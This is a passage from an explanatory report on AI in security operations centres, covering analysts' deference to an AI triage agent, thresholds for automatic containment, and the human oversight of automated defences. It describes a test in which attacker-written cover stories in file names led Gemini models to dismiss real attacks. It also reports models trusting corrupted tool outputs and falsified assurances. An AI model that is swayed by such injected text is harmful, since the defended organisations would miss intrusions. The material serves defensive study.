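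Part of the 29-point difference may come from the order of the emails rather than the verdict. Aware analysts saw the wrongly cleared email after the suspicious ones, among 19 harmless emails, while controls saw it at a random position. An analyst who has just read ten harmless emails in a row may expect the next one to be harmless too. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so comparing the two would separate the effect of the verdict from that of the order. However, Bono reports the results for planted errors only for the aware and control groups.

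The planted errors were probably also easier to spot than real ones. They came from malicious emails that the agent had originally caught, and an email the agent misses may be more likely to fool a person, so unaided analysts might miss more than 17% of the agent's real mistakes.

#### Were the analysts wrong to defer?

Analysts who accepted the agent's clearances may have had good reason to. Controls recognised 83% of the malicious emails with planted clearances, but they also judged 35% of the other cleared emails, which were harmless, to be malicious. If an analyst with those rates read 1,000 cleared emails, 50 of them malicious, she would suspect about 42 of the malicious emails and 333 of the harmless ones, so only about one in nine of her suspicions would be right.

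In the trial, correctly identifying a malicious email earned four points and correctly identifying a harmless one earned one. If an analyst suspects an email that the agent has judged harmless, and her suspicion has an 11% chance of being right, calling the email malicious earns 0.44 points on average and accepting the agent's verdict earns 0.89. She would usually have scored better by accepting the verdict despite her suspicion.

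A SOC may value the errors differently. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* gives a standard rule for deciding when to escalate:

escalate if P(attack) ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

C_FP is the cost of escalating something harmless, and C_FN is the cost of missing an attack. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is 20%, and an 11% suspicion isn't enough. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 9%, and the analyst should escalate. Deferring to the machine made sense under the trial's scoring, but it could be a mistake in a hospital, where one email can lead to months of disruption. The 11% is also an average. An analyst who finds a link to a fake login page has much stronger evidence and shouldn't discard it because of the machine's verdict.

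### What happens to 1,000 malicious emails

Suppose a company's employees report 5,000 emails, of which 1,000 are malicious, the same proportion as in the trial. The agent flags 800 of the malicious emails, clears the other 200, and wrongly flags 200 harmless ones. The table applies the trial's percentages to three ways of working.

| | Read everything without the agent | Read everything and see the verdicts | Read only what the agent accuses |
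|---|---|---|---|
| Emails that analysts read | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious emails missed among the agent's 800 catches | 144 | 96 | 96 |
| Malicious emails missed among the 200 it cleared | 34 | 92 | 200 |
| All malicious emails missed | 178 | 188 | 296 |
| Harmless emails called malicious | about 1,430 | 640 | about 110 |

When analysts read every email, showing them the agent's verdicts barely changes how many attacks they miss in total. They miss 58 more of the attacks that the agent cleared and 48 fewer of those it caught, although the second difference could easily be chance. The clearer benefit is that they wrongly flag less than half as many harmless emails.

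Microsoft's product works in the third way by default, closing the emails it judges harmless without an analyst reading them. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol and estimated its effects by combining the aware group's decisions on emails the agent judged malicious with the agent's own decisions on the rest. With the planted error rate and 20% of emails malicious, analysts would find about 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute as the controls. With a perfect agent and the original emails' 12% malicious rate, they would find 6.5 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from reading fewer emails and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations. When analysts read every email, they took about as long with the agent's help as without it.

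Precision also improved, averaging 88% under the resolve-benign protocol with the error-prone agent, compared with 42% in the control group. Fewer false positives mean that fewer employees lose legitimate emails and there is less follow-up work.

#### Should anyone read the emails it clears?

Bono argues that analysts shouldn't spend time on cleared emails because they would mostly agree with the agent. He also found no statistically significant loss of recall with the error-prone agent. Average recall was 79% for the controls and 70% under the protocol, and adjusting for analysts' experience reduced the difference to four percentage points.

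The time saving is a strong argument for not having analysts read the other 4,000 emails in the example. Analysts who see the verdicts would catch 108 more malicious emails by reading them, or one for every 37 read. At two minutes per email, each catch would take well over an hour. The analysts would also wrongly flag another 532 harmless emails. Many SOCs could find more attacks by spending those hours elsewhere.

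The claim that protection doesn't suffer is weaker. Under the protocol, analysts can't catch more than 80% of the malicious emails, because the agent has already closed the rest. The lack of a significant difference in a trial of this size doesn't show that the loss is small. Even analysts who deferred too much were a useful second check, catching more than half of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared.

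The protocol also depends on the agent staying as accurate as it was in testing. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a language model decided which alerts an analyst should see. The test included a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, so some harmless activity looked unusual. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack. This left between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found with no alert in the queue, so an analyst who saw only the queue would not have been alerted to them.

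A SOC that stops reading cleared alerts therefore needs another way to find out when clearances are wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

One remedy is to require analysts to record their own decision before they see the software's result. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and Liu and Gao cite research in which it reduced over-reliance. Bengio and colleagues report that slow, deliberate thinking can keep people from anchoring on the first suggestion they see.

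Results from the control group in Microsoft's trial suggest that analysts who hadn't seen the agent's verdict would flag about 37% of the emails it had cleared. Each of these would need a second look, and eight in nine would turn out to be harmless. Reviewing every email this way would cancel most of the time saved. It makes more sense for a small sample, or for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as closing an alert about a server that holds patient records.

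The trial didn't test this order of work. An analyst who decides first may still change her mind as soon as she sees that the agent's answer differs from hers, so the software should keep her original answer and ask for a reason when she changes it.

Better explanations are less certain to help. According to the research that Liu and Gao review, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. The screenshots at the university SOC made the companion's lookups easy to check, but the false clearances in Microsoft's trial came with explanations that only sounded plausible.

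### Telling analysts how reliable the machine is

Telling people how often a machine is wrong may not stop them from trusting it too much. Bono gave the aware group this information, and they still missed 46% of the false clearances. No group saw the verdicts without the accuracy figures, so the trial can't show whether the figures reduced deference or increased it. A 95% accuracy figure could easily reassure people. It is also an average over all cleared emails, so it doesn't help an analyst find the one in 20 that is malicious.

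A confidence score for each alert could do better if it is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of alerts with a score of 30% turn out to be attacks. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes combining such scores with the escalation rule above and a warning when the model is uncertain. In tests on a public dataset, this combination cut one detector's missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 but raised false alarms from about 12,000 to 18,000.

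Those results contain no human decisions, because the researchers simulated analysts by applying fixed thresholds. Their "misaligned" analysts escalated alerts with scores above 70%, and their "aligned" analysts followed the rule and escalated at about 9%. Lowering a threshold that far will nearly always catch more attacks. The researchers also planned a study with 40 participants but postponed it because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval, although the paper describes it partly in the past tense, as if they had already recruited the participants. It therefore remains unknown whether real analysts would escalate an alert with a score of 10% just because of an on-screen recommendation.

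### Planted cases and random audits

Bono's method could also serve as a routine test. A SOC could queue an old malicious email with a false verdict that it is safe, and show the same kind of email to other analysts without a verdict. The difference between the two miss rates would measure how much the verdict misled analysts. Bengio and colleagues mention similar "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on AI.

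For the test to distinguish reliably between miss rates of 17% and 46%, a SOC would need roughly 40 planted cases with the verdict and 40 without. A team of seven could do this with about a dozen cases each, spread over a few months. Detecting a smaller gap would take many more cases. Somebody also has to keep track of the planted cases so that nobody isolates a machine because of one or uses its false verdict to train a filter. The SOC should be able to withdraw them immediately during a real incident.

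Planted cases measure how analysts respond to mistakes that somebody thought of. In a random audit, which can find other mistakes, an auditor takes a random sample of the alerts that the machine or an analyst has closed and investigates them again from the beginning.

Auditors shouldn't see the agent's original verdict. If 5% of cleared emails are malicious, as in the trial, a sample of 200 will contain about ten malicious ones. At the trial's miss rates, auditors who didn't see the verdict would find about eight of them, and auditors who saw it would find about five. The second group would underestimate the agent's error rate by nearly half because they would repeat some of its errors.

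Audits work less well when attacks are very rare. If only one closed alert in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 200 will almost certainly contain none. That result would show with reasonable confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of closed alerts are attacks, which is 150 times the true rate. A SOC could get more from the same effort by sampling more heavily from alerts about important machines and from days when conditions changed. Audits also take time, so they can help a SOC detect and correct a failing agent but usually won't stop the attack it missed.

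### Practice without the tool

Analysts can't overrule an automated detector if they have forgotten how to do the detection themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% within three months of getting AI support. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Nobody seems to have measured the same effect in SOC analysts, but they too look for rare signs of trouble in a lot of normal material.

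Regular practice may also keep people attentive. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, it is well established that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. The evidence comes from general studies of automation, in which the operator typically takes over one continuous task. Triage is a series of separate decisions, so the benefit may differ.

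A SOC could switch off the verdicts for one shift in ten, or for a random tenth of alerts. Choosing alerts at random would keep analysts from saving their careful work for a particular day, and would also provide unaided results to compare with those from the planted cases. Analysts would handle those alerts more slowly, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people delegate to AI because it is convenient, so any rule that makes analysts work without it goes against their incentives. If managers judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, analysts will skip the practice.

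### AI reviewers can defer too

Since people defer to AI, a SOC might use a second AI system to check the first. But language models can also rely too much on other tools. Liu and Gao tested this with static analysers, programs that look for flaws in code without running it. They had 11 language-model configurations from four vendors judge whether pieces of code were vulnerable, and gave each one notes from an analyser, including some they had falsified. The falsified notes were either false assurances, which cited a safety check that didn't exist, or false alarms, which described an existing check as missing.

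The models made the same kind of mistake as Microsoft's analysts. False assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it. The model would look for the supposedly missing check, find it and correctly conclude that the code was safe. One DeepSeek model disputed at least 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

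The models failed mostly because they didn't check the claims. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked the same DeepSeek model to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. A model is more likely to search the code for a check when told it is missing than when told it is present. An analyst who reads "no evidence of phishing" may likewise not look further, though the experiment didn't involve people. It also covered only C and C++ code and included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

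Telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably solve the problem. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code but by only seven on the second, a gain that could have been chance. Asking the model to reach its own verdict before seeing the notes, the remedy that works for people, also did little against false assurances. Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. One call to the model checked every claim against the code, and a second call made the judgement with the refuted claims marked as false. On 300 new pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by six points, which wasn't statistically significant.

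Separate review has also helped with security alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that AI agents mostly missed attacks when they hadn't gathered all the relevant evidence. Asking an agent to review its work in the same conversation could introduce new errors. The researchers built a system in which one part commits to a conclusion and another, starting with a fresh context, looks for faults in it. The system also requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. Together, these changes cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%. The tests replayed public datasets, and the researchers still recommend human review for high-stakes decisions.

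A second opinion is much less useful if both reviewers rely on the same bad data. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested language models that investigated network traffic using tools, some of which returned corrupted output. When the models accepted the corrupted answer, 95% of their written explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. An attacker who can corrupt three of four tools can therefore create a false majority. Giving the models an extra score that pointed to the right answer helped less than it should have, because they sometimes misread it as support for the wrong one. A simple fixed rule that used the same score never made that mistake.

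## When the system may act without asking

When a detector raises an alert, software can contain the suspected attack immediately, ask a person first, or only record what happened. The tools at Target and the Irish health service only recorded the warnings, and both intruders carried on. But if every tool contained suspected attacks immediately, the software would keep cutting off people doing their jobs, because most alerts are false. An organisation has to choose a response for each kind of alert and each kind of machine, usually long before an incident.

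### When containing first is cheaper

Like the rule for escalating an alert, the choice between acting and asking weighs two costs. C is the cost of wrongful containment, such as the lost work of an employee whose laptop goes offline for no reason. L is the extra loss from waiting, which is the damage an attacker does between the alert and the moment a person approves the containment. If p is the probability that the alert is a real attack, acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting at once is cheaper when:

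(1 − p) × C < p × L

which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

The formula leaves out the cost of containing a real attack because, if the system waited, a person would approve the containment a little later and the company would incur the same cost.

The figures below are invented. Waiting costs the same in the first two rows, but a mistake costs 400 times as much on the payment server as on the laptop.

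| Containment | C | L | Act if the probability of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | $500 | $20,000 | about 2% |
| Isolate the payment server | $200,000 | $20,000 | about 91% |
| Isolate the laptop when an analyst can answer within minutes | $500 | $2,000 | 20% |
| Block only the payment server's connections to unfamiliar addresses | $2,000 | $20,000 | about 9% |

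If an alert has a 50% chance of being real, software should isolate the laptop immediately but ask before isolating the payment server. The last two rows show that the threshold also depends on the analyst's speed and the form of containment. When an analyst responds faster, an attack can do less damage during the wait, so the software should ask more often. The software can act on weaker evidence if the containment is milder, because a false alarm then causes less disruption.

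A similar calculation shows when the software should ask a person to review an alert and when it should only record it. A review is worthwhile if p × D is greater than r, where p is the chance of an attack, D is the loss that a person could still prevent, and r is the cost of the review. If a review costs $50 and could prevent a loss of $100,000, the software should ask whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. This rule works only while analysts have time for the reviews. On the unusual day in the base-rate example, the average alert would have passed this test, but the team could read only about one in 20. Reading one alert then meant risking missing something worse in another, and the $50 doesn't include that risk.

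### Confidence scores are not probabilities

The rule requires the actual probability of an attack, but software often has only a score, which may be far from that probability. Jérémy Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested language models on alerts from a simulated company. Every model that Canale fine-tuned gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because all its training examples used that number. If a company treated 0.9 as a probability, its software would isolate every laptop that the model labeled malicious and would never isolate the payment server, whatever the evidence.

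Canale tested two of Google's Gemini models without fine-tuning them. The smaller had a Brier score of 0.25 and the larger 0.18. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The smaller model's confidence was no better than always answering "50%", which would also score 0.25. Canale suggests calculating confidence outside the model's text and calibrating it on alerts kept out of training, but he hasn't tested this.

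During an outage, even a well-calibrated score can lead to an expensive mistake. Suppose 95% of a detector's strongest alerts are normally real, but the number of false ones increases tenfold during the outage. Only about 66% of the alerts are then real. If the software still uses 95%, it isolates the payment server at an expected cost of about $69,000, when asking first would have cost about $13,000.

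Attackers can also influence the score. Canale had a program write text into fields that an intruder controls, such as file names, and revise it after seeing the model's verdict. The smaller Gemini model dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without any such text, and 56% of the rest within eight attempts by the program. Gemini 4 dismissed four of 28 attacks without the text and 17% of the rest after one attempt, with no more in the next three. Direct orders such as "classify as benign" rarely worked. The successful texts were plausible cover stories, such as a debugging session the engineering team had authorised for an urgent repair.

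### Costs that change during an incident

Isolating an engineer's laptop may cost $500 on an ordinary day. If she is using it to repair the payment service during an outage, isolating it could prolong the outage and cost as much as isolating the payment server. The threshold for isolating her laptop then rises from about 2% to about 91%, while her emergency work makes the laptop look more suspicious.

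Waiting for an analyst can also become more harmful during an incident. An intruder who is reading files may do little extra harm in half an hour, but one who has started encrypting servers can do a great deal. Analysts also take longer to answer when they have hundreds of other alerts. A table of estimated harms written before the incident won't reflect these changes, so operators need a quick way to change it, and somebody has to remember to change it back.

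### The Entra lockouts

The formula also treats each decision separately, which can be disastrous when one error causes thousands of decisions. In April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that users couldn't log in through Microsoft Entra ID, which manages employees' accounts. Apostol (2025), in *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout*, reports that the lockouts followed alerts about leaked credentials.

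*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reproduces Microsoft support's explanation. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained some users' short-lived refresh tokens, when they should have held only metadata about them. These tokens let an app keep a person signed in without asking for a password again. Microsoft corrected the logging and cancelled the tokens to protect customers. In doing so, it "inadvertently generated alerts" that those users' credentials might have been compromised. It found no sign that anyone had gained unauthorised access to the tokens.

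Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) attributes the lockouts to a new component, MACE Credential Revocation, which Microsoft's quoted statement doesn't mention. Both accounts could be right if Microsoft used the component to cancel the tokens. The article's writer was locked out too, and his audit log shows that the component cancelled his sessions at 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April, about a minute after it first appeared in his organisation's directory. Microsoft's statement dates the alerts to Sunday 20 April, and nobody has explained the difference.

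Administrators had some evidence that the alerts were false. Petri reports that the lockouts also affected people who logged in without passwords, who are much less exposed to an ordinary password leak. But in the author's organisation, Microsoft's service health page showed no problem with Entra. He suspected a false positive and reset his password anyway, which was sensible because a reset takes little effort and a real leak is dangerous. Administrators could also mark affected users as safe. Petri recommends checking when each user's risk status last changed, to avoid clearing an account with a genuine leak.

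Automatic blocking probably makes sense for most leaked-credential alerts. A mistaken block usually means one person has to reset a password, so blocking requires little certainty that a credential has leaked, and a genuine report of a leak would often provide enough. The rule failed in April 2025 because a single administrative error had produced the whole batch of alerts, so the usual accuracy of such alerts no longer applied.

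### Rate limits and protected assets

A rate limit caps how many containment actions software can take in a given time before a person has to approve more. It is useful because the cost of each mistaken isolation usually rises with the number of machines isolated. A help desk that can restore 20 laptops an hour can undo 40 mistakes in two hours, but 2,000 would take 100 hours. If the average cost of a mistake then rises from $500 to $5,000, the probability of compromise needed to justify isolating each laptop rises from about 2% to 20%.

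A sudden burst of alerts also changes the probability of an attack. Suppose a company's detectors malfunction on a large scale twice a year, and a real attack hits thousands of its laptops once every ten years. When thousands of alerts arrive together, the chance that they are real is about 5%. That chance would justify isolating one laptop at a cost of $500, but not isolating 2,000 laptops at a cost of $5,000 each.

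If the company lets its software disconnect only 20 laptops an hour without approval, a faulty detector can do about $10,000 of damage in the first hour. The limit also slows the response to a real outbreak. If ransomware reaches 300 laptops, 280 of them stay connected while the software waits for approval. The software should therefore alert a person as soon as it reaches the limit and ask her for one decision about the whole group, since she won't have time to review 280 separate requests. An intruder who knows the limit might also use it up with decoys before starting the real attack.

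The limit has to be set where somebody can see the full extent of an error. The administrator who described the Entra lockouts had only one affected account in their organisation, so a local limit would never have triggered. Microsoft could more easily notice the sudden increase in lockouts across its customers.

Even one wrongful action can be unacceptable on some machines, so an organisation also needs a list of protected assets that software may not contain on its own. The payment server belongs on the list because few alerts are reliable enough to reach a 91% threshold. Directory servers, remote-access gateways and emergency accounts belong there because operators need them to reach the rollback controls and kill switches that end a mistaken response. The list should restrict only containment and leave detection on, since intruders often want these machines most. The list also protects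 against an attacker who makes the payment server look infected so that the organisation's defences will shut it down.

### Asking and acting in a simulation

Canale also simulated software that acts without asking. His simulated company had 200 employees and systems modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. The two-day run he used for this comparison included 73 attacks, and the detectors raised alerts about 39 of them.

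Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert after a delay drawn from a model of working hours. Under the other, a language model classified the alerts first. If it classified an alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, the software immediately isolated the affected machine or account. If it classified an alert as benign, the software closed it. A person reviewed all other alerts.

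| | A person reviews every alert | The model acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 of 73 | 17 of 73 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by people per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | none | 16 |
| Automatic actions against harmless activity per day | none | 2 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast, but it stopped only about half as many attacks. The medians also cover different sets of attacks. The 17 that the software stopped may have been unusually easy to recognise, so the result doesn't show that the software would have stopped the others 20 minutes sooner.

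Canale attributes part of the harm from automation to attacks that the model closed as benign. This harm comes from letting the model dismiss alerts, not from letting it isolate machines. A company could allow automatic isolation and send every other alert to a person. This might keep much of the speed and miss fewer attacks, but people would have to review more alerts. Canale did not simulate this arrangement.

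The wrongful actions included isolating an engineer during an incident, which is the most likely mistake during emergency work. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced automatic actions from 16 to 14 a day and wrongful ones from two to 1.3, so the share of correct actions rose from about 88% to 91%. Based on the costs in the earlier table, both the looser and stricter policies would be accurate enough for laptops, and the stricter one would roughly break even on the payment server.

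Those percentages would be much worse at a real company, because the simulation had about 49 attacks a day on 200 people. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the looser policy would take about one correct action a week and make two mistakes a day. About 7% of its actions would be correct. That accuracy would still justify isolating laptops at $500 each, but few other actions.

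Canale, the sole author, studied a fictional company, and his containment result comes from a single two-day run. He simulated human reviewers only as delays, leaving out factors such as fatigue and phone calls. He acknowledges many of these limits and has published his code and results. He also tested his detectors on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team had staged attacks. Within a limit of 100 false positives a day, the detectors found the staged attackers' activity only once. Canale would allow automatic action only in a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and the blast radius, the number of systems or people a mistake can affect, is small.

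### Limiting what the model may decide

In another set of simulations, Canale used fixed rules to limit the model's authority before it received an alert. Certain rare, severe alerts went straight to analysts, as did any alert the detectors gave a risk score of at least 0.9. The model could close a remaining alert only if it classified the alert as benign with a confidence of at least 0.9.

Over three two-day runs, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Fixed rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and whether analysts saw the other 25 depended on that verdict. Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and hid none of the 25. In three new runs, it hid four of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict. In the earlier setup, where it judged every alert, it had hidden 12 of 39.

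Most of that improvement came from better detectors, not from the fixed rules. The later system also linked alerts about the same people, devices and services before passing them to the model. In one run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks visible with the original alerts and 67% with the better ones, with the same number of false positives. Across the three runs, the limits on closing alerts kept only about four more of the 209 attacks visible and added 2.5 false positives a day. Checking the risk score before calling the model instead of afterwards cut model calls by 19% and changed no decisions.

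The rules mattered more when the model was weak. A small model that always stated a confidence of 0.9 hid 15 of the 25 attacks the rules let it decide on, because its confidence always met the requirement. It couldn't hide the other 102. But fixed rules can't keep an attack from being hidden if the detectors never notice it. The full system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on and only 17% of other types.

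Canale measured the effect of these rules on closing alerts, not on containing attacks. A company could apply the same idea to containment by deciding in advance which machines a model may isolate, how many, and on what evidence, but the simulation doesn't show how well that would work.

#### Why closing an alert needs evidence too

Software can also close alerts without asking, though this doesn't disconnect anyone. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, published in October 2026, examined why AI agents wrongly close alerts about real attacks. The researchers replayed records from a four-day attack and gave the agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them from the attack. The worst of the five common designs they tested missed 70.2% of the attack alerts.

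The agents often treated an empty search as evidence of safety. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But an agent that searches the wrong hour or misspells a machine's name will also find nothing. Four of the five designs also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody would look at a closed alert again.

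When agents reviewed their own work, one design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. The researchers' own system, which used a separate reviewer, missed only 3.1% of attack alerts but escalated 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs.

Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule, so the 3.1% is less impressive than it looks. A filter that escalated only alerts from those two rules would have missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, although nobody could have known that in advance. The study is good evidence about how agents go wrong, but weaker evidence that the new system would catch a wide variety of attacks.

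### Is approval worth the delay?

Some security leaders think waiting for human approval has become too dangerous. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSousa, who told the RSAC security conference that keeping a person in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". He also said a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. The opinion piece *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues for letting AI detect and fix threats at machine speed.

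If an attack really takes thirty seconds, L is close to the full cost of the breach and no approval process can help. But even automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes in Canale's simulation, so the argument is strongest for simple defences that block a connection immediately, and weaker for an agent that first has to gather evidence. The argument also concerns only the cost of waiting: a fast attack lowers the threshold for isolating a payment server, but wrongly isolating it is just as expensive as before.

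The other objection to approval is that people can't give it properly at scale. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that human approval is common but not always advisable, since companies will soon have thousands of agents. Markus Nispel similarly argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that human oversight alone fails with AI agents. The 76 reviews a day in Canale's simulation would take 57 hours at the 45-minute median that practitioners reported to Prophet Security, so a small team would have to approve most requests after a glance. Microsoft's phishing trial suggests that a glance isn't enough, because analysts who saw the AI's verdict often accepted its mistakes.

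The threshold rule can take this into account. Let q be the share of wrongful actions that an approver would actually stop. Software should then act without asking when:

p > qC ÷ (qC + L)

| Share of wrongful actions the approver stops | Threshold for the payment server |
|---|---|
| 100% | 91% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% |

If the approver never rejects a request, asking her only adds delay, but that doesn't make automatic action safe. With a 50% chance of an attack, isolating the payment server still has an expected cost of $100,000. It is usually better to make the approver more effective by sending her fewer requests with better evidence. For example, a company could let software isolate ordinary laptops without asking, so that analysts can focus on servers.

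Supporters of human oversight tend to focus on high-risk actions. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the conference wanted organisations to use AI in defence but keep human oversight of these actions. They also wanted each agent to have its own identity, permissions limited to its task, and an audit trail. These controls help even when nobody approves individual actions, because they limit what an agent can do and record what it did. Jon Oltsik, interviewed by SiliconANGLE, said that "humans are still necessary to make decisions" and that organisations need to think harder about where in the process people should make them.

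Many people in this debate have a financial interest in it. Google Cloud sells AI security products and gains if customers conclude that people are too slow. Vendors that sell identity and governance tools gain if customers worry about uncontrolled agents. SiliconANGLE discloses that theCUBE, which filmed the interview with Oltsik, is a paid media partner of Black Hat. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but a company needs evidence of how often attacks like the claimed thirty-second breach happen before it rewrites its procedures around them.

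The two sides may disagree less than their headlines suggest. A person can't usefully approve every blocked network address, and the Entra lockouts show what can happen when an automatic response spreads before anyone checks it. The two sides mainly disagree about which actions are disruptive enough to justify a delay, and the answer is different for a laptop than for a payment server.

### Levels of automation

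Several frameworks split the range from manual work to full automation into levels. *Augmented Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (Roch, 2024) lists five: decision support, human approval, human veto, automation that keeps people informed, and full automation. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars. At its Manual level, a person does everything. At Advisory, AI recommends an action and a person carries it out. At Supervised, AI carries out the action after a person approves it. At Conditional, AI acts alone within set limits and a person handles the exceptions. At Independent, AI acts alone and a person audits its work afterwards.

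The levels don't match exactly. The table gives the closest equivalents and applies them to a suspicious laptop.

| Zeltser | Roch | What happens to the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | No equivalent | An analyst investigates and isolates it |
| Advisory | Decision support | Software recommends isolation and an analyst does it |
| Supervised | Human approval | Software isolates it once an analyst approves |
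| No separate level | Human veto | Software isolates it after ten minutes unless an analyst cancels |
| Conditional | No exact equivalent | Software isolates up to 20 laptops an hour and asks about the rest |
| Independent | Automated with information, or fully automated | Software isolates it and an auditor may check later |

Approval and veto requests look similar on a screen but have opposite results when nobody answers. A system that needs approval to isolate a laptop leaves it connected, while one that gives analysts a chance to veto goes ahead and isolates it. Analysts are most likely to miss a request during a large incident, when the detector is also least reliable, so a veto can then become automatic action. A veto suits actions that would be acceptable without review, such as isolating an ordinary laptop, but is a poor choice for isolating a payment server.

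Writing for the SANS Institute, Zeltser says that the biggest increase in authority comes in the move from Supervised to Conditional, because a person no longer approves each action. He also recommends setting a separate level for each kind of action (reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting), since the harm an agent can do varies greatly between them. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails might read every mailbox on its own but need approval to delete anything permanently.

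Zeltser recommends weighing how much a mistake would affect against how quickly somebody can reverse it. Changing an action can therefore be better than requiring approval for it. For example, if the agent quarantines emails so that an administrator can restore them, this lowers C in the threshold rule, and the agent can handle routine removals alone.

Zeltser's matrix has one row for each task in which an AI's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records the level of autonomy, the person accountable for the AI's actions, the point at which a person can approve or reverse them, the remaining risk, and the events that would reopen the decision. Permission expires on a set date. An agent might lose some autonomy after removing two legitimate emails in a quarter, and a significant change of model should prompt a new decision because the trust was based on the old model's performance.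 Many organisations have no such record. Zeltser cites the 2026 SANS AI survey, in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security work under a strict policy and 39% said they used it informally with no policy.

The matrix organises people's judgements but doesn't calculate the right level. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose a formula for that, with every quantity between 0 and 1:

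autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. With both weights at 0.5, a complexity of 0.6, a risk of 0.8 and trust of 0.5, autonomy is 0.65. That falls between the paper's second level, about 0.4 to 0.6, and its third, about 0.7 to 0.8.

The formula shouldn't be used to decide whether software may shut down a payment server, although it reflects the sensible idea that difficult and dangerous tasks need more human involvement. If trust is 1, autonomy is 1 however great the risk. If trust is 0 and both weights, complexity and risk are all 1, autonomy is −1, which is meaningless. The formula also leaves out the harm caused by waiting, so it gives the same result for a slow intruder and for ransomware that is already spreading. Mohsin and colleagues treat trust as a combination of explainability, past performance and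 low uncertainty, so a system could gain autonomy by giving better explanations even if it made just as many mistakes.

Analysts may not want the middle levels of automation, where they share tasks with software. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response and found that they preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated. One possible reason is that approving software's decisions makes analysts responsible for work they didn't do and have little time to check. The survey did not measure how well analysts performed under each arrangement.

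Tilbury and Flowerday advise introducing automation gradually so that analysts accept it. A company could also respect the preference by letting software gather evidence and isolate ordinary laptops by itself, while people decide what to do about protected servers. A few decisions would still be shared. For example, when an attacker may be inside the payment server, an analyst working from scratch could take 45 minutes to reach a decision. She will usually be faster if software has already collected the records and prepared the containment for her approval.

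## How operators stop, limit and undo automated defences

Suppose someone has blacklisted the company's own remote-access gateway, as in the earlier example, and a playbook has disabled 1,000 accounts by the time an operator notices. She has to stop the playbook, keep the other defences running and restore the disabled accounts. A control that does one of these may not do the others.

### What each control changes

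The table lists the main controls. The times are rough and vary between products.

| Control | What it changes | How fast | How widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-only mode | The detector keeps running but takes no action | Seconds to minutes | One rule or one product |
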